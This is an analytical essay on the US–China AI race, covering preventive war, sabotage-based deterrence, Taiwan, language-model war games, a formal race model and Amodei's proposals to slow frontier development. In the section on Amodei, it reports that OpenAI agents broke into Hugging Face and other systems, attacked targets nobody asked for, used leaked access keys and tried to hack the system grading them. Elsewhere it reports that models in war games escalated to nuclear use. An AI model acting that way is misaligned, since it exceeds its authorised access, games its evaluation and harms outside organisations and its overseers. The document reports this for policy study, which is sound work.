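They doubt that anyone would need to bomb data centres. Burying one deep underground would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and bring the project's cost to several hundred billion dollars, and hackers and disloyal employees could still sabotage it. To keep the stand-off from becoming a war, they want governments to tell each other how they would escalate, build large data centres far from cities, and allow inspections that can distinguish a dangerous project from an ordinary commercial service. They also want governments to agree not to fortify data centres, much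 as the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences against nuclear missiles.

*Superintelligence Strategy* supports competing with China by making chips and drones in America and putting AI to use quickly. But it opposes an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence, which satellites could easily spot and China would probably try to stop.

RAND's Michael Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, so a threat to do so is not credible. Cyberattacks are the obvious alternative, and they look more feasible than they did in 2025 because AI models have since broken into AISI's hardened test network, although nobody was defending it. In a real attack, the country behind in AI would have to break into systems defended by the leading country's better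 models.

Mazarr also doubts that intelligence about a rival's progress would ever be good enough to justify starting a war, especially as there is no obvious point at which to attack. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) agrees that reliable observation is harder than the proposal admits. A defence of the plan, AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, replies that intelligence agencies and cyber commands already spy on rival technology and prepare to disrupt it, and that Chinese analysts are surely as alert to AI as American ones. That makes it likely that both sides will watch each other, but they could still misjudge what they see.

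In an earlier essay, Mazarr, Mueller and their RAND colleague Iskander Rehman called the threat "unilateral and coercive". According to the same defence, however, sabotage would be self-defence, because pursuing dominance through superintelligence "can be considered an act of war". This reasoning is dangerous if both governments accept it. The White House has announced that it seeks global dominance in AI, so Beijing could use it to justify attacking American data centres.

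MAIM is also less like nuclear deterrence than its name implies. Under mutual assured destruction, a country is safe as long as it doesn't launch its weapons, and both sides know whether it has. To stay safe under MAIM, a country has to refrain from research that may look like ordinary business. Mueller adds that threats of retaliation work badly against covert sabotage, because the victim may not know who did it or even that it happened. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) accepts that countries may end up in mutual sabotage by default, but allows that they could get there by escalating their attacks as well as by holding back. The proposal is more convincing as a forecast of how China might react to an attempted monopoly than as a way to keep the peace.

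### How likely is such a war?

Four RAND researchers, including Mueller, described six ways AI could contribute to a major war in a 2025 article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists:

- AI makes a country so much stronger that its leaders see new opportunities for aggression.
- A country attacks to stop a rival from getting that far ahead.
- War becomes cheaper in lives and money, so leaders are readier to start one.
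- AI causes economic and social upheaval, and leaders pick a fight abroad to distract people.
- A military AI system does something nobody intended and starts or worsens a crisis.
- AI gives leaders wrong or very aggressive advice.

They judged that none of these was likely to trigger a major war directly. Leaders usually try to calm crises, nuclear weapons discourage attacks, and human oversight and crisis procedures reduce the risk further.

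*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), another RAND study, also found that preventive war was unlikely. But it found an attack relatively more likely from a country that already had AGI and wanted to keep its monopoly than from one trying to prevent a monopoly. One possible reason is that a country with AGI would know how valuable it was, while its rival would have to rely on a forecast. On this finding, if the United States gets AGI first, it would be more likely to attack than China, a possibility that advocates of American leadership seldom consider. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union during the American nuclear monopoly, which is somewhat reassuring, but it did seriously consider crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, as Hendrycks and his co-authors point out.

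Mueller gives reasons China might not want to attack even if it were losing the AI race. It could let the Americans do the expensive work and then steal the results, expecting to use them better than the Americans would. Chinese leaders might also doubt that the US government could control an AGI that belonged to a private company.

The October 2026 paper by Rendall and colleagues is less reassuring. They name three dangers in a race to superintelligence: a rival may win, the race may cause a war, and humans may lose control of the AI. They find it hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over a rival's apparently harmless research, and they expect many politicians to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But they think this could change if one country's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. In 1962 the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

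They also describe ways a race could lead to war without anyone planning a preventive attack. Faster weapons leave less time to decide in a crisis. Nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count aircraft, so both sides might expect to win. One side might also enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already disabled part of its defences. Fearon's 1995 article treats such hidden information as the other main reason rational governments fight, because each side has an incentive to exaggerate its strength and its rival knows it.

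RAND and Rendall's group disagree less than their tone suggests. Both think a planned preventive war is unlikely, and neither estimates the probability. A low probability can still be worrying when the war might be nuclear. A 1% chance each year, for example, would add up to almost 10% over a decade.

### Taiwan

Taiwan is the most likely place for a war between the United States and China, and TSMC's factories there make most of the world's advanced chips. The dispute is much older than AI. Beijing claims the island, while Washington sells it weapons without saying whether US forces would defend it. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to end in war, though they offer little evidence.

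The chip controls could make war more likely by changing what each side would lose. A war over Taiwan would probably stop production at TSMC, and the United States would lose its main source of new AI chips, while Chinese factories would keep producing their weaker ones. China would also lose chips made at TSMC, including the Nvidia H200s it is now allowed to buy, but the less it is allowed to buy, the less it would lose. An attack on Taiwan could therefore shrink the American lead in compute without an attack on American soil, which makes it a more plausible preventive war than a strike on data centres in Virginia.

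China could not expect to gain much computing power by capturing the factories, because they depend on ASML's machines and on foreign parts and technicians. It would also have to accept enormous economic damage and the risk of nuclear war. Going to war over AI would make sense only if Beijing believed that AI would soon decide the balance of power, and its public plans suggest that it doesn't. The controls weaken one reason for China to keep the peace over Taiwan, but others remain.

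The factories also make compromise harder. Fearon argued in 1995 that countries struggle to bargain over territory that would strengthen whoever gets it. In 1939 Finland refused to give Stalin some small islands, partly because it feared he would use them to press for more, and the Soviet Union invaded. Powell (2006) showed that such disputes and preventive wars have the same underlying cause, which is that making a concession now changes future bargaining power.

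An American lead in military AI, as opposed to chips, could help deter an attack on Taiwan. Fearon warned in 2025 that if China got much better AI targeting first, it could disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an invasion. Those forces are already vulnerable to Chinese missiles. He guesses that once both sides have such AI, it will favour the defender, because attackers have to move in the open. That would be especially true of an army crossing the Taiwan Strait.

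Making more chips in America, as Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend, would reduce what China could gain by halting TSMC's production. It would also leave the United States with less at stake in Taiwan, and Beijing might conclude that Washington had become less willing to defend the island.

### War games with language models in command

In January 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues published *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, which tested how five language models behave when they make the decisions in a crisis. Each model ran eight fictional countries at once for 14 turns, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five tended to escalate, often unpredictably, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

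In February 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London published a study in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers against one another. In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, a smaller type meant for the battlefield. All-out nuclear war was much rarer, and no model surrendered in any game.

Payne's games don't show whether people would have done better. In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models agreed with the experts on many choices but could be more aggressive, and their behavior changed considerably when the scenario did. Nothing was at stake for the models in any of these studies, and newer models may behave differently.

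AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, which describes the King's College study as one of scores on the subject, argues that AI won't start a nuclear war any time soon because leaders would not hand over the decision to launch. Biden and Xi said in Lima that humans should keep control of that decision. Rendall and colleagues are less sure about weaker nuclear powers that are losing ground, and point to the Soviet "dead hand" system, which automated part of the decision to retaliate. A more immediate danger is that officers under time pressure will trust a model's advice too much. The war games are a good reason to test such advice thoroughly before using it, but countries in a race have an incentive to skip the tests.

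### Making a lead less threatening

Mueller sorts the ways to prevent attacks on AI projects into three groups. A country can protect its data centres and build spare ones, but this is expensive and, according to Hendrycks and his co-authors, may alarm a rival. It can threaten to retaliate, but this threat is much less credible against secret sabotage than against a missile strike. Or it can make peace more attractive to the rival by being open about its projects or sharing technology.

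Fearon's theory supports sharing, because a rising country can sometimes avoid a preventive war by giving up part of its new strength. European powers used to let their rivals take compensating territory for this reason. In the worked example, if the leader shared enough to give the rival a 35% chance of winning a later war instead of 10%, the rival's chance would fall by only 15 points, and it would no longer be certain to choose war. Selling chips to China might work this way, but it would also make China stronger if war came anyway. The United States would be giving up some deterrence to reduce China's motive for a preventive attack.

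Washington could also promise not to threaten the Chinese government's survival, however strong American AI became. But a later president could break that promise, which is the weakness Fearon identified. The promise would be more believable if the United States left China certain that it could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Trump's plan for a national missile shield, the Golden Dome, makes China less certain of that, even if Fearon is right that no such shield can be perfect.

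*The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), from RAND, recommends that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare to counter whatever AI-enabled weapons an adversary develops, rather than try to win the AI race or slow it. A country that can withstand its rival's breakthroughs has less reason to fear falling behind, and so less reason to strike first. The same would be true of China, so an American government that wanted to lead safely would benefit if China had good defences too.

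## Does racing make AI itself less safe?

Premise 5 also requires that seeking a lead does not make humans lose control of AI. Anthropic thinks a large lead protects that control, because a developer far in front has time to be careful. Critics reply that a country has to race to get far in front, and that developers cut safety work when they race. A lead may help the country that has it even if the race to get it makes every developer less careful, so whether this requirement is met depends on which effect is larger.

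### A mathematical model of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) combine both effects in a small model. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winning team's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

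If there are two teams and each knows how capable the other is, the outcome depends on the lead and the enmity between them.

The lead is the difference between the two teams' capabilities. Total safety lowers a team's score by one unit, so a team with a lead of 0.2 can adopt a fifth of total safety and still tie with a rival that takes no precautions. If total safety added 30 months to a project, a lead of 0.2 would be six months.

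Enmity is how much a team would mind losing to the other. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and the other team's success at 1 minus the enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks the other team's success would be as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the lead is 0.2, the enmity is 0.5, and the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6. The trailing team can overtake by setting its own safety just below 0.4. It would then have almost a 40% chance of a success worth 1, for an expected value of about 0.4. If it stays behind, the leader has a 60% chance of a success worth only 0.5 to the trailing team, for an expected value of 0.3. The trailing team will therefore overtake. The leader expects this, so it has to lower its own safety until the trailing team would no longer gain by overtaking.

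For any safety level s that the leader chooses, overtaking is worth s − lead to the trailing team and staying behind is worth s × (1 − enmity). These are equal when

s = lead ÷ enmity

This is the highest safety level the leader can choose, up to a maximum of 1. In the example, it chooses 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster.

Now suppose that Washington tightens its chip controls. The American lead grows by half, to 0.3, but Beijing comes to fear an American victory more, and enmity also grows by half, to 0.75. The leader's safety is still 0.4, and the risk is still 60%. Other combinations give different results:

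| What happens | Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new controls | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Lead grows, enmity stays the same | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| Both grow by half | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Lead grows by half, enmity doubles | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| Lead stays the same, enmity halves | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 20% |

These numbers are invented, and nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. But in this model, a bigger lead makes AI safer only if the lead grows proportionally more than enmity does. The trailing team's enmity is what limits the leader, so if the US is ahead, how Beijing would feel about losing matters most.

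Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing more about the teams' capabilities makes the race more dangerous. For two teams with an enmity of 1, whose capabilities could lie anywhere from 0 to 2, their formulas give an average chance of disaster of zero if neither team knows either capability, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each knows both. A leader that learns its rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners. This complicates the case for openness as a way to prevent war, since inspections that reassure a rival might also show the leader how small its lead is. But secrecy makes it harder for teams to build the trust that lowers enmity.

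### What the race model leaves out

In the race model, the teams choose their safety levels once, and the first to finish wins everything. Real developers release a new AI model every few months and can change course if one goes badly. The race model also assumes that a losing team's AI can't cause a disaster, but a company in third place could still lose control of a dangerous system.

The model assumes that safety work always slows a team down, but accidents cause delays too. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, points out that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back by weeks or months. The model also assumes that a team with a large enough lead can make its AI completely safe. But if nobody knows how to control a superintelligent system, a lead won't by itself provide that knowledge.

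With more than two teams, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the team in second place. When an American company leads, the runner-up is usually another American company. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei as saying that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Limits on China's chips don't widen the gap between them. American companies may fear each other's success less than China's, which would make the race safer, but the model by Armstrong and colleagues doesn't capture this because it gives every team the same enmity.

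The model also does not show whether chip controls increase enmity, or by how much. The trade-off in the example is an assumption, and evidence for it has to come from how China behaves.

### Why Amodei wants to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called in September for developers to improve their models more slowly. He wrote that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones.

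Amodei cited two developments. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because models had become good at helping to build their successors. The second was that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. The agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group, and tried to hack the system that graded their work. Amodei fears that in six to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers. He added that similar but less serious incidents had happened at other companies, including his own.

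Parrack reports that OpenAI's agents also took over a German software wiki to use as a message board, collected US Census data with access keys they had found online, and got into a Medicare statistics portal and a state parks app in Australia. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of such activity.

These incidents show that developers can already lose control of their systems on a small scale. They do not show that competition was the cause, since a company with no rivals could also test its agents carelessly. But a company that expects to be overtaken within months has a strong reason not to pause to find out what went wrong.

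Amodei proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises.
2. Companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where competition law stands in the way.
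3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify that they comply.

### Why he would also limit China's compute

Amodei thinks an extra year or two for safety research, before models reach critical levels of ability, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. But he thinks democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead, or Chinese developers would pass them and run the same risks with less care. In November he put the American lead over China at rarely more than six to 12 months, according to Michael Parekh's newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*. That is too short for a delay of a year or two, so democracies would have to lengthen their lead or persuade China to slow down as well. Amodei wants them to try both.

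In his September essay, Amodei urged the US government to block sales of powerful chips and chipmaking tools to China, and to act against smuggling and remote access. In November he backed the three chip bills in the defence bill.

China's commerce ministry called the September essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology policy commentator, said that Amodei admits he will eventually need China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Another researcher, Liu Shaoshan, argued that once people describe AI as deciding national security and the future of civilisation, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" rather than an ordinary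 business.

We would expect this reaction if chip controls raise enmity, but it is weak evidence that they do. The ministry regularly condemns American chip policy, and it treated one executive's essay as US government policy even though the government disliked the essay. Within a week, Chinese and American officials had agreed to open an emergency line for AI incidents. A country can also seek cooperation while trying to stay ahead, as Kennedy showed. But this requires China to accept limits while the United States tries to keep it behind, which was Molotov's complaint about the Baruch Plan.

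### What Anthropic has committed to

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, followed on 30 November with a plan for legislation and a list of steps that Anthropic was taking without waiting for a law. He proposed that Congress require:

- a risk assessment each time a company starts to train a frontier model or use it internally;
- tests by the government or licensed outsiders, with the power to block a model;
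- evaluators inside every frontier company;
- a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable model to improve later ones;
- limits on training or using more capable models until safety and security have improved to match.

The wait is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Amodei wrote that AI was not yet capable of it but might be soon, and that it would be dangerous for any company to try it.

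Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait of its own. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research on making later models more capable, but it can use it for safety and security work. It has also delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, from November until January at the earliest. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that during the delay Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. According to Parekh's newsletter, Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security, and has paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves its filters against misuse.

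These steps hurt the company, especially the paused releases, which came in the same month as its stock market debut. But Amodei is waiting at most a quarter as long as he recommends for everybody. The Straits Times took this as a sign of the pressure on AI companies, whose investors want new models. It is better evidence than the Hugging Face incident that racing makes AI less safe, because a developer has taken a smaller precaution than the one it says is right, while its competitors remain free to take none.

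Amodei wants a "race to the top", in which one company's good practices spread because job applicants and customers prefer them, and he thinks this works best if that company leads. But he concedes that a leading company speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic therefore draws its competitors into two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence. He thinks the first race doesn't make up for the second, because he considers even the best current safety practices badly inadequate.

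In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can start a race to the bottom, but objects to letting the leading company decide how fast everyone should go. Amodei's November plan partly meets that objection, because a government agency would set the length of the wait and could extend it. But until Congress passes such a law, Anthropic sets its own limits and can drop them.

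### Is 14 days enough?

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, thinks the commitment is almost worthless. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that six more generations of Claude will take AI beyond human control. Waiting 14 days for each generation would then delay a catastrophe by only 84 days. He had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei had seemed to him to be offering to slow to 50. Amodei now seems to him to be offering to slow only to 85, and Häggström thinks the only sensible thing is to stop the car.

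Häggström believes that anyone on course to destroy the world should delay it, whatever their competitors do. Few people who shared his estimate of the danger would disagree. Amodei doesn't share it, because he thinks developers can make the risks "very small" with the right choices. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

Even 84 days may overstate the delay, because Anthropic's researchers can keep working with older models during each wait. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports median estimates of the real delay from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. Waits of 14 days throughout a period of rapid self-improvement would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Waits of 60 to 90 days would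 postpone the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. The six-week delay in pretraining, which Amodei called very substantial, would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. These forecasts are highly uncertain, and the group thinks the estimate of two or three days is slightly too low.

Lifland still welcomes the 14-day wait, partly as practice for longer ones. His deeper disagreement is that he thinks safety research needs many years, far more than the American lead can provide. He would therefore have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, show China that it was serious, and try hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. He would have it resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing to China.

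If Amodei is right that a year or two would be enough, a larger American lead could provide enough time for most of the safety work, and chip controls are part of the solution. No lead that anyone expects the United States to get is long enough if Lifland is right, and the country needs China's agreement more than a few extra months. There is little evidence for either figure, since both are estimates of how long it will take to solve an unsolved problem.

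### Would slowing down give up the lead?

President Trump responded to the September essay by saying that whoever wins AI, wins. Thiessen (2026) makes the most serious version of this objection in *The AI danger that matters most?*, a Washington Post column. He quotes Chris Brose, president of the defence company Anduril, who argues that falling behind in AI would be worse than falling behind in missiles was during the Cold War. A country short of missiles could build more, but if AI builds better AI, the country in front improves faster and its rival may never catch up.

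Brose sells AI-driven weapons and has an interest in speed, but his reasoning is sound if self-improvement works as he expects. The same assumption makes racing more dangerous, because an AI that improves too fast for a rival to catch up is also likely to improve too fast for its developers to understand. A country might never recover from losing control of such an AI either.

Leavy (2026) argues in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* that nobody can apply Amodei's rules to open-weight models, which nobody can recall once they are released, and that the United States would therefore leave that market to China. Developers downloaded Qwen, Alibaba's open model, three billion times in six months. Leaving the market to China would be a real drawback, but Amodei's November plan would cover only companies at or near the frontier, so American companies could still publish weaker open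 models.

Parrack, who assumes that slowing down is worthwhile for safety, argues that the United States could do so without losing to China. He estimates that the country has about nine times China's compute, more than the sixfold advantage that Rhodium Group found. A leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, which he thinks might make its research 1.9 times as fast. It could therefore match the Chinese company's research with roughly 29% of its compute (1 ÷ 3.5) and use the rest for safety, security and customers. On this view, the compute advantage matters more than a lead of a few months in models, and slowing down would not erase it.

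Parrack's argument depends on the US keeping its compute advantage, so people who want to slow down have a reason to support chip controls. It also depends on China being unable to steal what American companies develop. He accepts that the companies' security is not good enough to stop a determined government, and says slowing down would also give them time to improve it.

### How talk of a race weakens safety law

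Fear of losing can also weaken the rules that would bind every developer. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. People who hold this belief treat each month of extra speed as worth more to national security than any reduction in risk. That reasoning rules out almost any safety rule, because almost all rules take time to follow. If rival governments all reason this way, each removes its safeguards out of fear of the others, and all end up less safe.

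Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, gives several American examples. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Supporters warned that the country would lose the race to China without it. At the Paris summit that February, Vice President JD Vance said that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. Google and OpenAI both stressed global competition in their advice on Trump's AI plan.

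Abiri then asks whether deregulation would deliver what its supporters promise, even on their own terms.

Supporters of racing promise a lasting lead. Abiri replies that AI spreads too fast for a lead to last, and cites a fall in the performance gap between American and Chinese models from 9% to 2% in 13 months. Such percentages measure the gap poorly, but better measures also put it at only a few months. A short lead can still matter, as it does in hacking, but it has to be worth whatever safety a country gave up to get it.

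Abiri argues that clear rules often help companies by reducing uncertainty, and that environmental standards helped to create Tesla and its Chinese competitor BYD without destroying the car industry. Much of the research on how regulation affects competitiveness concerns environmental law, and it has generally found small effects. That research supports rules on testing and reporting, but it doesn't show that every safety rule would have so little effect. A 90-day wait, for example, is meant to slow developers down.

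They also promise greater security. Abiri's case is strongest here, because a country that removes safeguards exposes its own people first. Rules on screening orders for synthetic DNA, for example, make it harder for anyone to build a biological weapon with help from any country's model. An American lead over China does not reduce that danger.

Appeals to the race do not always defeat regulation. The ban on state AI laws never took effect, and states have so far led the way in regulating AI. Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. But he also claims that democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead. That makes safety depend on the race too, even though he and Trump draw opposite conclusions about regulation.

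### A race to win and a race to survive

Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who worked on AI policy, told the House committee on China in 2025 that the United States was in two races. The first was for commercial, military and political advantage, which he thought America could and should win through faster adoption, exports to allies and less regulation. The second was the race to superintelligence, in which he saw humanity competing against time and its own creation. He said this race "cannot be won – only survived". He recommended a narrow dialogue with Beijing on superintelligence, and perhaps a treaty if the two countries could verify it.

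Beall's distinction lets a politician support an American lead without supporting a race to build something that nobody can control. It also partly addresses the concerns of critics such as Abiri, since a country could loosen the rules on using AI in offices and factories while tightening those on superintelligence. Sanders and Casar's bill would also forbid superintelligence, but it would pause development of the advanced models on which Beall wants America to compete.

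In the terms of Armstrong and colleagues' model, Beall doubts that any lead is large enough to make superintelligence safe. He would rather both teams stopped before either built it, but rational teams in the model never stop unless they reach an agreement.

The two races are hard to separate because they involve the same companies, chips and models. A model that writes software for a bank can also write software for training its successor, and the profits from selling it help pay for the next one. Amodei's waiting period is meant to separate the two uses. A company could sell a new model at once but would have to wait before using it to build a better one. Evaluators inside an American company might be able to check that it had waited, but China has not agreed to let anyone check this in its data centres.
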